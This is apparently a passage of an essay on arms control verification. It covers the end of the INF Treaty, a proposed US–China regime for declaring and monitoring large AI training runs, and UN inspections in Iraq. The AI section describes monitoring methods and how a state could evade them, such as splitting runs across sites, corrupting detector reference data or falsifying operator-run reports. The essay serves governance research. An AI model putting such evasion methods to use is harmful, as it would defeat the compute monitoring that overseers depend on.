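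Coe and Vaynman reply that this opposition resulted mostly from the trade-off. In their view, American hawks and doves disagreed about how likely Soviet cheating was and how much it would matter. If inspections had revealed only whether the Soviets were complying, a president could have demanded as many inspections as the most suspicious senator wanted, and Moscow would have had no reason to refuse.

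This works for a senator whose real worry is cheating, but not for one who wants the new missiles for their own sake or expects to win votes by opposing any deal. Perle fits the theory poorly because, according to Perkovich, he promoted a zero-missile proposal to help pay for more weapons.

The Soviet evidence also fits both explanations. Coe and Vaynman argue that Soviet leaders reassessed the danger of inspections and found it small. But Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, wrote in his memoirs that the Soviets had opposed inspections mainly to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies", which Coe and Vaynman take to mean weaknesses that threatened particular officials' positions. Inspections would even have helped Gorbachev oversee his own military. If so, the generals had resisted inspections partly to protect themselves, and the treaty became possible when politicians with different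 interests overruled them, though the danger to the country may not have changed much.

Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, raises a different objection to treating arms control as a way for both sides to save money. He argues that states also use it to gain an advantage, for example by limiting the weapons in which a rival is ahead. The INF Treaty partly fits this description, because the Soviet Union had the larger force and so had to destroy more missiles. Coe and Vaynman answer that a state seeking superiority should still want it as cheaply as possible. That is true, but the rival also has to agree, and a deal that gives one state superiority may leave the other with less than it expects from an arms race.

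### How the treaty ended

The INF Treaty had no end date, but the right to station inspectors at the two factories lasted at least three years and at most thirteen, so it had run out by the summer of 2001. The commission that handled compliance questions last met in 2003, according to a 2012 history by Bohlen and colleagues.

Russia's view of the treaty was changing too. The limits bound the United States and the Soviet Union's successor states, while other countries, some of them much closer to Russia, remained free to build such missiles. Between 2005 and 2007, senior Russian officials suggested that Russia might withdraw unless the treaty became global. The proposal failed. Perkovich says Russia later cheated by deploying a missile the treaty prohibited, and suggests it may have done so because the military balance had shifted against it since 1987. The US State Department addressed Russian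 compliance in every edition of its arms control report from 2014 to 2018.

President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw from the treaty, citing Russia's violation. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its participation and gave formal notice, and Russia suspended its own participation in response. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019 (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019). Pifer argued at the time in *RIP INF* that Trump did not have to withdraw.

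The United States accused Russia of a violation years before withdrawing from the treaty, but detection alone did not bring Russia back into compliance. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the only punishment for a violation is losing the deal, which deters a state only while it values what the deal gives it. In 1987 the Soviet Union gave up its missiles to get rid of the Pershing II. If Russian leaders three decades later cared less about American restraint and more about other countries' missiles, they had less to lose by being caught.

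## Monitoring large AI training runs: an agreement both sides could want

The INF Treaty abolished a class of weapons. A weaker agreement on AI would let both sides build what they liked, as long as neither did it in secret. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines such an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance every training run that needs more than a set amount of compute (the work done by AI chips) and let the other monitor it. Any undeclared run above the threshold would break the agreement.

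Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, offers this agreement as a case for analysis, not a draft treaty. A real agreement would also need the cooperation of other countries that host AI chips and cloud services. In his version, each government would pass laws requiring AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The two governments would jointly run a technical secretariat, which would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. The governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences.

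### What each side has to want

Each government would learn that its rival had begun a very large training run early enough to respond. Daley thinks both could want this if they expect AI development to continue, if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if a sudden emergency effort to catch up would harm each of them more than secrecy would help.

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether a lead lasts. Suppose that without the agreement one country will pull ahead in secret. The leader gains g from the surprise, and the other loses s in the scramble to catch up. With the agreement, neither happens and both get zero. A country that gives itself a probability q of being the leader expects

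qg − (1 − q)s

from secrecy. It prefers the agreement when this is negative, which means when q is less than s/(g + s). With invented values of g = 2 and s = 5, the limit is about 71 per cent. If the two countries agree about the odds, both will sign unless one of them is a heavy favourite.

Even a side that is very likely to lead the race might agree to monitoring in exchange for a trade concession. If its chance of leading is 90 per cent, it expects to gain 1.3 from an unmonitored race, while the other side expects to lose 4.3. A concession worth between 1.3 and 4.3 would leave both better off than an unmonitored race would.

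If the lead is permanent, whatever the leader wins the other country loses, and g and s are both 50. The limit then falls to 50 per cent, and one country is above it unless the odds are exactly even. A country with a 90 per cent chance of winning expects 40 from secrecy, and the other expects −40. To get the likely leader to agree, the likely laggard would have to hand over the full 40 it expected to lose, so the agreement produces no surplus, however good the monitoring is.

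Daley reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic. If a large enough lead is decisive, a country that expects to fall behind may welcome warning, but the country ahead has no incentive to take part. He therefore assumes that a bargaining range exists, without claiming to show it. He also limits the comparison with nuclear weapons to verification methods. Some nuclear agreements rested on parity and on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it, but a race for a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

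Governments' beliefs about the race matter as much as the truth. With g = 2 and s = 5, two countries that each put their own chances of winning at 75 per cent would both refuse the agreement, although they can't both be right. Beliefs may also change after signing. A breakthrough that made leads look durable could make a willing party unwilling, and the other side's declarations might then alarm it instead of reassuring it.

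### What monitors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four claims: that a country's declared computations happened as declared, that they complied with the rules, that its known data centres did no other large computation, and that it has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips that could do the forbidden work.

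A country that wanted to cheat would do so on whichever claim was hardest to check, so the system is about as good as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute RAND, consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Smaller violations could be indistinguishable from measurement error.

The agreement Daley describes makes one of the four claims easy because its rules concern only the size of a run and whether the country declared it, so monitors needn't judge what a model can do. A total such as training compute is most of what matters for a warning agreement. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that such a total is too little evidence of compliance with more ambitious rules, for example that a government must approve each model before use.

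At known data centres, monitors could compare the computing time available with the computing time they can account for. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If monitors can account for 7 million of them, 200,000 remain. A run that needs five million chip-hours can't fit into that gap, but it could be spread across many such sites, or over 25 months at one site.

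To deal with hidden data centres, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking advanced chips instead of searching for the buildings. The supply chain for these chips is narrow, whereas covert sites may be hard to find and several modest ones may be able to share a single training run. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that the chips stayed there. They would also need to trace chips sold before the agreement, which Baker and colleagues consider a challenge.

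All of this has to happen quickly. Daley points out that if monitors discover a run only after the country has trained and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning. In terms of Fearon's formula, the detection lag has to be shorter than the run. Daley therefore wants evidence during training, a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious site, and penalties that can increase in steps, such as closer inspection followed by a loss of market access.

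### Six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each layer is a group of similar methods that, if fully developed, could check all four claims without the other layers.

| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip used | Chips have security flaws, and a rival may have made them |
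| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical traces of the work | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A violation may involve few people, all of them loyal |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies and admissions | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Secretly collected evidence | Other countries may be unable to check it |

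The chip-based layer would give the clearest view because it records the computation directly. It needs secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could then keep a signed log of what the chip did. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data, revealing only the result. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of it. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that chips can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated how several organisations can inspect code together and then run it on one another's private data.

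These features weren't built to withstand attacks by the government that owns the chip. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own versions of this technology and those of its competitor AMD. Owners often cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million flawed chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, also finds it unclear whether the security assumptions behind these protected areas of a chip are acceptable.

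Separate devices avoid some of these problems. The two countries could design simple taps and sensors together, inspect them, and attach them to chips already in use. But the devices would measure the computation only from outside, so someone would have to compare their readings with the declared work. One method is to re-run random pieces of a declared training run on a small cluster that both sides have secured and check whether the results match.

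The other three layers depend on people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone who knows of a violation has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If 287 people know, the chance of at least one report is about 94 per cent, but if only 20 know, it is about 18 per cent. A government would therefore keep the group small and watch it closely, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people an AI project needs. But staff could also expose tampering with chips or sensors, which makes the other layers more reliable.

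### How long it would take

None of the published estimates describes a complete system that countries could use today. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) judges that countries cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. The report says a focused programme might design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months. New security features in chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock.

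Scher and Thiergart sound more hopeful about the near term. They think countries could verify many agreements very soon if they had the political will, because access can replace technology. For example, inspectors who may enter a data centre, count its chips and watch its doors don't need a chip that reports its location. Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research, although developers could probably design and test one protective device for existing chips in under two years.

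Later surveys reach similar conclusions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists physical inspection and power monitoring as ready for use, but on-chip compute meters and cryptographic proof of training as still in research and development. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI compute. Seven rely on inspectors at the site, four on mechanisms in chips, and four on devices outside the chips.

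Rival governments could use inspection now, but it would reveal much that has nothing to do with compliance. The methods designed to reveal only compliance mostly need more work. Two governments that wanted an agreement next year would therefore have to accept more exposure than two that could wait five years. But after five years, one of them might have a lead it no longer wanted to declare.

The estimates also come from researchers' judgement, not from experience with a working system. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

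### What the first tests found

Some of that research has begun. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work (answering queries and idling). The detector flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating.

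It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. Kimpson also reports two other experiments from 2026, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, which used labelled examples of training instead. Their detectors were 97 and 98 per cent accurate, but did much worse against some disguises absent from those examples.

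Kimpson's detector depends on its reference recordings. If they leave out a kind of permitted work, the detector raises constant alarms and everyone can see the mistake, but it may raise no alarm during hidden training if the operator has corrupted them. The test used a small model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm isn't enough to establish a rate, and a real system could combine readings from many chips before alerting anyone. But Coe and Vaynman's model left out false alarms, and here most alarms could be false. Cankaya warns that the agreement will collapse if the parties treat every fault as cheating, but that if they get used to excusing faults, a cheat can claim to have had one. He wants them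 to agree beforehand on a procedure that ends in a finding of either error or intent.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested a different signal, the amount of data that passes between machines. Machines that train a model together must keep exchanging their corrections to it, while those that answer users' queries can work almost alone. For DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, one set of corrections is 1.34 trillion bytes at two bytes per parameter. A machine that sends and receives a set every ten seconds handles roughly 260 billion bytes a second. A group of 72 chips answering queries needs only 1.4 million bytes a second if each chip produces 10,000 word fragments a second at two bytes each.

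Sarbakysh and Moskvin found a gap of similar size on a test system with four chips in two machines. Training moved about a billion bytes a second between the machines, while answering queries moved about 10,000 bytes a second. Even a training method designed to communicate rarely could still be told apart from answering queries. A cap on the connection between machines could therefore make large-scale training impractically slow while still letting a company serve its customers. But the operator controlled the monitoring software in this prototype and could easily have falsified its reports. The gap may also be smaller for newer training methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which most of the computation goes to producing answers rather than adjusting the model.

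A third project exists as a design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that computes a hash of all the traffic entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The monitoring country receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the monitoring country picks hashes at random, and the operator must submit the matching data to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to anyone.

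Random checks work well here even though the traffic is enormous. If a fraction p of the records is false, k checks will find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of finding one, however many records there are. The device should make it very hard to send the results of a secret computation out through the monitored cables, though it would not directly detect the computation itself. Guards and inspectors would still have to make sure there were no other cables. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

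These experiments are encouraging evidence that detection can work in a laboratory, but they are much weaker evidence that it would work against a government with months to study the system and thousands of chips to practise on.

### When one data centre serves civilian and military users

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is worst when monitors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work are done together. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, have studied which technologies cause this problem. Daley draws on their work to ask whether outsiders can distinguish the forbidden use from the permitted one and how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry.

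Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from a distance. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons. Monitors have to look more closely when a technology's uses are hard to distinguish, and a closer look exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is deeply integrated with other activities. Daley thinks this helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system, though he also blames disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

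AI data centres fall between these cases. Like a silo, the building is hard to hide, because thousands of chips need a great deal of electricity, cooling and networking. The work inside is more like a fermenter's, since one cluster may run commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Monitors who wanted to confirm the size of a training run might ask how many chips the cluster has, how they connect and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support its armed forces. A rival planning sabotage, or trying to win an unrestricted race, would find all of this useful.

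If the two governments exempted military data centres, each would know exactly where the other could hide an undeclared run. Harack and colleagues instead assume that an agreement may have to cover even very sensitive computing, and look for ways to make that tolerable. Governments could start now by keeping AI facilities away from advanced military equipment. They could also build a neutral data centre together, where agreed programs would check secret records and release only the result. A perfect version of this arrangement would remove the trade-off, but Harack and colleagues expect a good approximation at best.

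Baker and colleagues consider the location and ownership of data centres far less sensitive than the models and code inside them. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although an attacker could have used this information to choose targets.

Daley is more worried about what a rival could infer over time. Even if monitors reported only that a country had complied, a series of reports could show how often its laboratories begin large experiments. A rival could learn much more by combining the reports with satellite images, hiring records and electricity use data. A government also has to consider what future AI systems might extract from data it hands over today. Daley therefore wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, instead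 of relying on their promise to ignore everything else. He considers it unproven that this can be done for advanced AI data centres against a hostile state.

### Three inspections or seven

Even if engineers measured exactly how much each method detects and reveals, the governments would still have to decide how much detection was enough. Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Technical evidence limits what is plausible, since instruments have known error rates and evasion takes resources, but political leaders decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

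Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the treaty would have to allow some inspections of suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number based on how much uncertainty it would accept, not on seismology, and inspections also offered opportunities for spying. The two sides also disagreed on other points and never concluded the full ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

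An invented example shows why experts could not have settled the number of inspections. If instruments record 50 unexplained events in a year and one is a secret test, inspectors who choose sites at random will find it 6 per cent of the time with three visits and 14 per cent with seven. In practice they would choose the most suspicious events and do better. Cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the harm from exposure is greater than the expected gain. Three random visits are therefore enough if the harm from exposure is more than about 17 times the expected gain, and seven are enough if it is more than about seven times the gain. Seismologists can estimate the number of unexplained events, but not how much Soviet leaders feared exposure or how much they would have gained from one secret test.

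Uncertainty of this kind is useful to people who dislike the agreement for other reasons. During the test-ban debate, experts knew that a country could muffle the signal of an underground explosion, but how hard this would be in practice depended on geology, construction and the other traces the explosion would leave. Opponents of a ban chose assumptions that made muffling look easy and said any remaining possibility of a hidden test was too much. Supporters stressed how hard muffling would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. Both sides made technical claims, but the science alone did not settle which standard to adopt.

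A compute threshold would raise similar questions. The governments would have to decide what size of secret run the system must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. They would also need a rule for adding up the compute used in a run split among several companies or countries.

The threshold would not stay adequate for long. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then three years after signing, a run just below the limit could produce a model that would originally have needed about eight times the limit. Newer systems can also gain abilities by using more compute to answer a question, which requires no new training run to declare. Daley accepts that training compute is only a temporary warning sign and that the parties would have to revise what they monitor. Baker and colleagues don't expect any fixed limit to hold indefinitely either. They see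 verification as a way to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley's central claim is that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors may see. The other side is then less certain of compliance, and its legislators, security agencies and military officials can use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better AI can speed up both parts of this cycle, because a tool that finds hidden training runs can also find secrets in harmless data. An advance in monitoring could therefore leave fewer agreements that both sides would accept.

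That would be a serious problem for anyone who hopes that research alone will make a treaty possible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Daley has good historical examples of the separate links, but no case in which the whole loop destroyed an agreement that both governments wanted. The loop also has to keep gaining strength to destroy an agreement. If each new demand for access is smaller than the last, the two sides can still agree.

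In the INF talks, the Americans instead narrowed their demands for access and accepted that some violations might go undetected. But by 1987 both governments strongly wanted that treaty, and each had thousands of other warheads to rely on if the other cheated. Washington and Beijing might be less willing to accept a few undetected training runs if they thought that one such run could decide the race. The loop is probably most dangerous when the parties have little interest in the agreement, because a small increase in suspicion is then enough to end the agreement.

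Daley proposes to slow the process down by having experts whom both sides trust try to defeat the monitoring system under conditions agreed in advance. The experts would keep the methods of evasion secret but publish their conclusions and the range of uncertainty. A government that wanted more access would have to point to a weakness found in testing. The findings would settle nothing if either side distrusted the experts.

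Daley would begin this work before governments commit to positions. For nuclear testing, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and trying out methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so he suggests short rounds of testing that companies, government agencies and independent scientists could begin unofficially or in separate national exercises. The tests would measure what each system detects, what information it leaks and how soon it gives warning.

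## Iraq, 1991–2003: inspections that did not prevent war

In April 1991, about five weeks after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, United Nations Security Council Resolution 687 set the terms of a lasting ceasefire. It required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometres, and to let inspectors check that it had done so. Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons, but the United States invaded in 2003, arguing that Iraq still had them.

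In Iraq, the winners of a war sent inspectors to the loser, whereas the INF Treaty let each side inspect the other. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq could never accept enough monitoring to reassure the United States, because the same inspections would have helped the Americans overthrow its government. If so, inspections that revealed less might have prevented the war. Coe had earlier argued, in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012), that keeping the peace had become more expensive than fighting. In that case, proof that Iraq had disarmed would not have been enough.

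### What Iraq destroyed and what it hid

A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear one. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, the burden of proof lay with Iraq. Iraq had to declare its programmes in full, and the inspectors had to check the declarations and report to the Security Council. The Council tied the lifting of economic sanctions to Iraq's disarmament.

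Iraq had already shown that it could hide a large weapons programme. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein moved the nuclear work underground and told his scientists to avoid foreign purchases that might alert intelligence agencies. In August 1990 the programme became a crash effort to build a bomb within six months. The United States and the IAEA discovered how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that uses Iraqi government records captured in 2003.

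After the ceasefire, Saddam initially wanted to restart the programme. The threat of renewed force changed his mind, and he ordered officials to destroy the weapons and hide the work behind them. Hussein Kamil, his son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, persuaded him to declare only what the inspectors already knew. Iraqi leaders expected the inspections to be short. But destroying weapons and records in secret also removed much of the evidence that could later have proved their compliance.

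In 1995 Kamil fled Iraq after a family quarrel. The government assumed he would tell the inspectors everything and hurried to make new admissions. Until then it had concealed most of its biological weapons programme and parts of its nuclear programme, despite four years of inspections.

At an event the Arms Control Association published as *Disarming Iraq*, the association's director, Daryl Kimball, said that UNSCOM and the IAEA had rid the country of most of its prohibited capabilities without full Iraqi cooperation. But each late admission by Iraq gave other governments a reason to suspect there was more to find. UNSCOM began asking to enter presidential palaces and security service offices, and Iraq resisted. In December 1998 the inspectors left shortly before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned.

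### Four months of inspections, then an invasion

Late in 2002, with American forces gathering in the region, Saddam let inspectors back in. Hans Blix led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, and Mohamed ElBaradei led the IAEA. In January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that Iraq was opening sites promptly but had not resolved old questions, such as what had happened to its anthrax and nerve agent. On 7 March he reported more active cooperation. Iraq had begun destroying missiles that exceeded the range limit, and Blix thought the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. ElBaradei reported that the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

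The invasion began on 20 March. American search teams had still found no prohibited weapons in June, when the Arms Control Association interviewed Blix for *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies set up to continue the search, reported its main findings in 2004. According to Coe and Vaynman, the group concluded that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

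The inspectors were right to doubt that Iraq had a nuclear programme in 2003, but American officials also had good reason to suspect that Saddam had kept his ambitions. An accurate report on Iraq's weapons in 2003 could not have shown what Iraq would do in 2010.

### Why Iraq blocked inspections

Coe and Vaynman begin with how little outsiders could learn without access. Iraq still had the experts it needed to rebuild its weapons, and American intelligence had already missed much of Iraq's earlier work. In 1997, 1999 and 2002, American agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing weapons. They had little direct evidence, but they expected little because Iraq was so good at hiding its work.

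A hypothetical example shows why finding nothing was so unpersuasive. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a secret programme exists, and that intelligence agencies would miss a real programme nine times out of ten. If the agencies find nothing, the analyst should still think the chance is about 78 per cent. If inspectors with full access would miss a real programme only one time in ten, their finding nothing should lower the estimate from 80 per cent to about 29 per cent.

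Coe and Vaynman think inspections of that quality were possible and would have cost little compared with a war. The Iraq Survey Group searched the country at modest cost even during an insurgency. Full access was unacceptable to Saddam because of the other information inspectors would pick up. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and kept him alive. Inspectors couldn't examine the palaces or the Office without learning how he protected himself.

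Saddam had good reason to worry about who would receive that information. The United States was secretly helping his opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In recordings of his meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with his security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested he might also be protecting himself.

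This is the transparency–security trade-off from the INF talks, except that the secrets concerned Saddam Hussein's survival more than the strength of his army. The trade-off explains the disputes over the palaces well. But the concealment began in 1991, before those disputes, and *Sanctions with Inspectors* offers a better explanation for the early years, which is that Iraqi leaders feared that admitting to past weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack and make friendly governments less willing to defend them.

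They also came to believe that they would gain nothing from honesty. In a recorded meeting in August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Between 1996 and 1998 he became increasingly convinced that the sanctions would never end. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds that fear of an American plan to remove him also affected Iraq's behaviour, but mainly later in the decade, when the Clinton administration made it clearer that sanctions would last as long as he stayed in power.

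Another well-known explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he still had the weapons. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new support for this in the captured records, and Coe and Vaynman also think investigators gave it too much weight.

The two fears needed different remedies. If Saddam feared spies, narrower inspections or a monitor he trusted might have helped, as the scanner at Votkinsk helped the Soviet Union. If he doubted that sanctions would ever end, he needed a believable promise from Washington, because UNSCOM could report on Iraq's compliance but had no power to hold the United States to its side of the bargain.

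### When peace costs more than war

In Fearon's $100 example, each party expects $30 from fighting, so together they would gain $40 by avoiding war. Coe's theory of "costly peace" drops the assumption that avoiding war costs nothing.

Suppose the two parties can keep the peace only by spending a combined $45 on guards, patrols, sanctions and inspections. That leaves $55 to divide, whichever of them pays. Each still needs at least $30 to prefer peace to war, so no division satisfies both. In general, war follows when peace costs more than war, which costs $40 in this example. Inspections are part of the cost of peace, so a monitoring system could be accurate and still be too expensive to keep the peace.

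War can happen this way even if one side dreads it. If the stronger party has a 95 per cent chance of winning, it expects to gain $75 from war, and the weaker party expects to lose $15. If peace still costs $45, the weaker party could hand over the remaining $55 and pay another $15 to avoid being attacked, but the stronger party would get only $70, so it would do better by fighting.

Coe also counts any policing that continues after a war as one of the war's costs, which can make peace cheaper than war. If the winner has to spend $10 on an occupation, war leaves the two sides with $50 in total instead of $60. Peace that costs $45 leaves them with $55, so they can reach an agreement after all.

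### How Coe applies the theory to Iraq

In Coe's account, the expensive peace was containment, the American policy of keeping Saddam weak without removing him. It combined sanctions with troops stationed nearby, no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq, inspections and occasional air strikes. Its burdens included lost trade, the diplomatic work of holding a coalition together and the poverty that sanctions caused among ordinary Iraqis. The inspectors' budget was a small part of the total, and Coe and Vaynman treat it as negligible next to the costs of arming and war.

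Both governments would have been better off if Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and the United States had stopped paying for containment. Coe argues that Iraq could not make this promise believable. Iraq's temptation to cheat depended on its chance of being caught, as in Coe's later model with Vaynman. Coe thinks that chance would have been very low without containment, since Iraq had deceived outsiders for years.

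Washington was also unwilling to let Iraq arm freely, which left containment or war. In Coe's model, war occurs when it costs less than containment.

During the 1990s, sanctions weakened Iraq's army while American forces became more precise and better coordinated, so officials expected a war to be quicker and cheaper. Containment, meanwhile, became harder to maintain. The Oil-for-Food programme let Iraq sell oil to buy civilian goods. Saddam could choose who received the oil contracts, and he used them to win over France, Russia and China. Iraq's neighbours also smuggled goods across its borders. To restore containment, the United States would have had to compensate the neighbours' governments and do much of the enforcement alone.

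Containment had also looked cheaper at first because American officials didn't expect it to last. In 1991 the first Bush administration thought Iraq's generals would soon overthrow Saddam. Coe counts eight serious attempts to remove him over the following years, all of which failed. By 2002 the CIA director reportedly gave a new attempt a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success.

The $100 example shows how much the chance of a coup mattered. A cost of $4.50 a year that continues for ever is worth $45 today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance each year that a coup ends the need for it, the expected cost is roughly half as much, and peace is cheaper than a $40 war. Once hope of a coup disappears, the expected cost rises back to $45 and war becomes cheaper.

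Coe's account explains the timing of the American invasion, which fear of hidden weapons alone does not. Inspectors caught Iraq concealing weapons work several times in the early 1990s, when international support for force was strong, but the United States did not invade. It prepared to invade in 2002, when American intelligence thought Iraq was still five to seven years from a nuclear weapon. Coe adds that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were probably necessary for the invasion, because they made the American public willing to support such a war.

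The cost estimates are much weaker evidence for the theory. *War in Iraq versus Containment* (Davis, Murphy and Topel, 2006) estimated the cost of both policies using only information available before the invasion. According to Coe's summary, it put the cost of war between $100 billion and $870 billion, and the cost of containment between $300 billion and $700 billion. In 2002, the economist William Nordhaus had estimated that war would cost between $100 billion and about $2 trillion. Neither study put a dollar value on diplomatic or political harm.

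These ranges are so wide that officials could reasonably have believed either policy was cheaper, so the figures would have fitted Coe's theory whichever policy they chose. Coe acknowledges that his evidence is not conclusive. Records of what officials expected the two policies to cost, and of whether those expectations changed before the decision to invade, would make the theory easier to test.

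### Could better inspections have prevented the war?

Coe has given two different explanations of why inspections did not prevent the war. In 2012 he wrote that the reason for war would have remained even if inspectors had confidently reported that Iraq had disarmed. In 2019 he and Vaynman blamed the transparency–security trade-off. They argued that if inspections had posed no danger to Saddam, Iraq could have opened everything to inspectors, which would have satisfied the United States and prevented the war.

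The 2012 and 2019 claims are easier to reconcile if the first concerns a single report and the second concerns permanent inspections. A report that Iraq had no weapons in March 2003 would not have stopped it from rearming later, so the United States would still have had to pay for containment. Permanent inspections with full access would have raised the chance of detection. If they raised it enough, Iraq would have had no reason to cheat, and the United States could have dropped the sanctions and patrols. Saddam's fear for his safety ruled out such inspections, which left costly containment as the only peaceful option.

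Permanent inspections would also have been politically difficult to sustain. Before the war, The Washington Institute warned that if inspectors returned, found little and declared the dismantling finished, governments would struggle to maintain the will for the years of further monitoring that were supposed to keep Iraq disarmed.

Saddam's fear of inspections also poorly explains the last few months before the war. An inspection of a palace might have helped someone plan a coup, but an invasion was almost certain to destroy his government. Coe argued in 2012 that Saddam would have chosen full cooperation over certain defeat. Iraq did cooperate more in the winter of 2002–03 than it had for years.

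Saddam Hussein may not have believed that defeat was certain. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Russia and France had assured him that they would block any American proposal for UN military action, and he may have hoped that the Council would promise to lift sanctions if inspectors found nothing by a set date. He may also have thought that the Americans would invade no matter how much he revealed. If so, giving inspectors more access would have put him in more danger without protecting him from invasion.

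### Did Washington want disarmament or a new government?

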